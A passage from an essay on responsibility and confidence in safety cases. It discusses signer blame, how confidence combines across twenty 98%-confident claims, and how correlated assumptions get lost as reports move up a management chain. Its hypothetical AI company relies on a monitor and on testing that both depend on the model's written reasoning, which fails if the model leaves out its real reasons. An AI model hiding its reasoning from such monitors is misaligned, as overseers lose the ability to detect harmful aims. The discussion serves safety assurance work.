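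A signer therefore deserves blame for a fault if they could realistically have discovered it, or could realistically have refused to sign without knowing more. A hospital's safety officer can't realistically discover a flaw deep inside a supplier's language model. But the officer can know that the supplier has refused to answer a question, and can withhold approval because of it. If the hospital would punish the officer for withholding approval, it has made the officer a crumple zone and should take most of the blame.

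Missouri's written disclaimer is a good idea for safety cases too, because it lets a signer take responsibility for only what they can answer for. But it could easily be abused. If Gillum and Havens had both disclaimed the connections, the walkways would have been just as weak even though the paperwork was in order. A disclaimer should have to name the person who accepts responsibility for the part the signer leaves out.

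Holding the signer responsible does not excuse other people. In Missouri, Duncan still lost his licence and the firm lost its certificate. Habgood-Coote would likewise hold both the guarantor and the contributor accountable if a contributor had lied or done poor work. Similarly, a supplier who hides a fault is no less guilty because a clinician signed a form.

### Twenty claims at 98%

Suppose none of these problems exist. The specialists are honest and competent, and the signer has excellent reasons to trust each of them. Suppose also that the safety case rests on 20 claims, each with a specialist who is rightly 98% confident in it, and that the system is safe if all 20 are true. How confident should the signer be?

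Suppose a signer relies on 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98.

To see why, picture 1,000 systems, each with a safety case like this one. Every claim is false in 20 of them.

| How the errors are related | Systems in which all 20 claims are true |
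|---|---|
| No system ever has more than one false claim | 600 |
| Errors are independent | About 668 |
| The same 20 systems have all the false claims | 980 |

The specialists are equally accurate in every row. In the top row, their errors fall on different systems, so 20 errors in each of 20 claims affect 400 systems. In the bottom row, the errors all fall on the same 20 systems.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced the method that DeepMind's reviewers used, includes calculations for the two lower figures. For a strictly deductive argument, the paper multiplies together the confidence in each claim, giving 0.67. For looser arguments, it adds up the doubts (20 × 0.02 = 0.40), leaving a confidence of at least 0.60. It describes the second calculation as often highly conservative.

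Both calculations can discourage honesty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that adding any uncertain claim lowers the total. If an engineer notices that the argument has relied all along on a twenty-first assumption, also 98% likely to be true, writing it down cuts the multiplied figure from 0.67 to 0.65. The system is just as safe and the signer understands it better, but the number is worse. A team with a target to meet would have a reason to leave the assumption out.

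Overlapping errors lower the risk in the bottom row of the table because this safety case needs every claim to be true. Any one error would cause harm, and when errors overlap, fewer systems contain one. Overlap raises the risk when some claims are supposed to back up others, because the backup fails when the system needs it. The shared power supply made the car in the brake example more dangerous for this reason, since the car needed only one working lane. Real safety cases usually contain both kinds of claim, so a signer who knows only that some errors overlap can't tell whether the overlap raises or lowers the risk.

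No specialist tells the signer which claims depend on the same evidence, because that is not part of any one specialist's subject. The person responsible for claim 4 knows what could make it false, but may not know that claim 15 depends on the same test data. The person responsible for claim 15 may not know either. There are 190 pairs among 20 claims, and in most organisations nobody has the job of comparing them. The signer can't get this information by trusting the specialists more, because they have already told the signer everything they know.

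A safety case that integrates knowledge therefore has to give the evidence for each claim and state how the claims are related. It should show which claims the conclusion needs and which are backups, and list the assumptions that several claims share. An entry could be as short as "the test data are representative: claims 4, 9 and 15". The team would probably learn more from writing this list than from refining the 98%, and a signer could read it in a few minutes.

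### From the safety engineer to the chief executive

Barrett and colleagues left open how a chief executive could justify trusting a chain of managers that ends with the safety engineers. The relation between claims is the part of the argument most likely to be lost along such a chain.

In a hypothetical case, an AI company wants to let a model change the company's software without supervision. A safety engineer is 98% confident that a monitor would stop the model from doing anything harmful. An engineer on another team is 98% confident that testing would have revealed any harmful aims. The company comes to harm only if both engineers are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

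But both engineers rely on the reasoning the model writes down before it acts. Suppose half of each engineer's doubt comes from the possibility that the model leaves out its real reasons. A single fault would then defeat both protections, and the chance of harm would be at least 1 in 100, or 25 times as high.

Each engineer mentions this assumption to their team leader. The team leaders have only a page each, so one reports that monitoring is adequate and the other that testing found no problems. The technical director combines the two reports and tells the chief executive that the company has two strong and separate protections. Everyone in the chain has good reason to trust the person below, and both engineers are right about their own work. The only error is the word "separate", which the technical director introduced.

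Hardwig describes a chain of trust that, in simplified form, involves four people. The first knows one fact and the second knows another. The third accepts both facts on trust and knows that together they imply the conclusion. The fourth trusts the third. Neither of the first two people supplies the step that joins the facts, so the third must, and Hardwig assumes that this person can. In the AI company, this job falls to the technical director, who thinks the two reports fit together but has never checked.

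The chief executive can rely on the technical director for this step too, but needs evidence that the director has taken it. The chief executive should ask which assumptions, if false, would make more than one protection fail. Asking whether the system is safe will produce very little evidence. A director who has thought about it will have an answer ready, and one who says there are no such assumptions should have to explain how they looked for them.

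The chief executive could then put the same question to one of the safety engineers, without going through the managers. Hardwig points out that consulting more experts extends a layperson's dependence instead of ending it. A second expert is still useful if they reached their opinion independently. Asking QinetiQ about the Nimrod would have been much less useful, because QinetiQ had seen the same presentation as everyone else.

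Companies can make the director's task easier by grouping the claims in the safety case. If they divide 20 claims into four groups of five, each group leader has 10 pairs of claims to compare and the director has six pairs of groups, which is manageable. But this would fail in the example, where monitoring and testing are in different groups, unless the leaders pass their assumptions up along with their conclusions. Those assumptions should be among the last things cut from a one-page summary.

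With this arrangement, the technical director can meet the tracing condition by understanding how the protections fit together, accepting responsibility for that judgement, and having the power to stop the project. The chief executive's job is more limited, but they cannot leave all the understanding to the director, because they will also make later decisions that affect the protections. If another team proposes a faster model that no longer writes out its reasoning, the chief executive needs to know that adopting it would remove both of the company's protections at once, but does not need to know how the monitor works.
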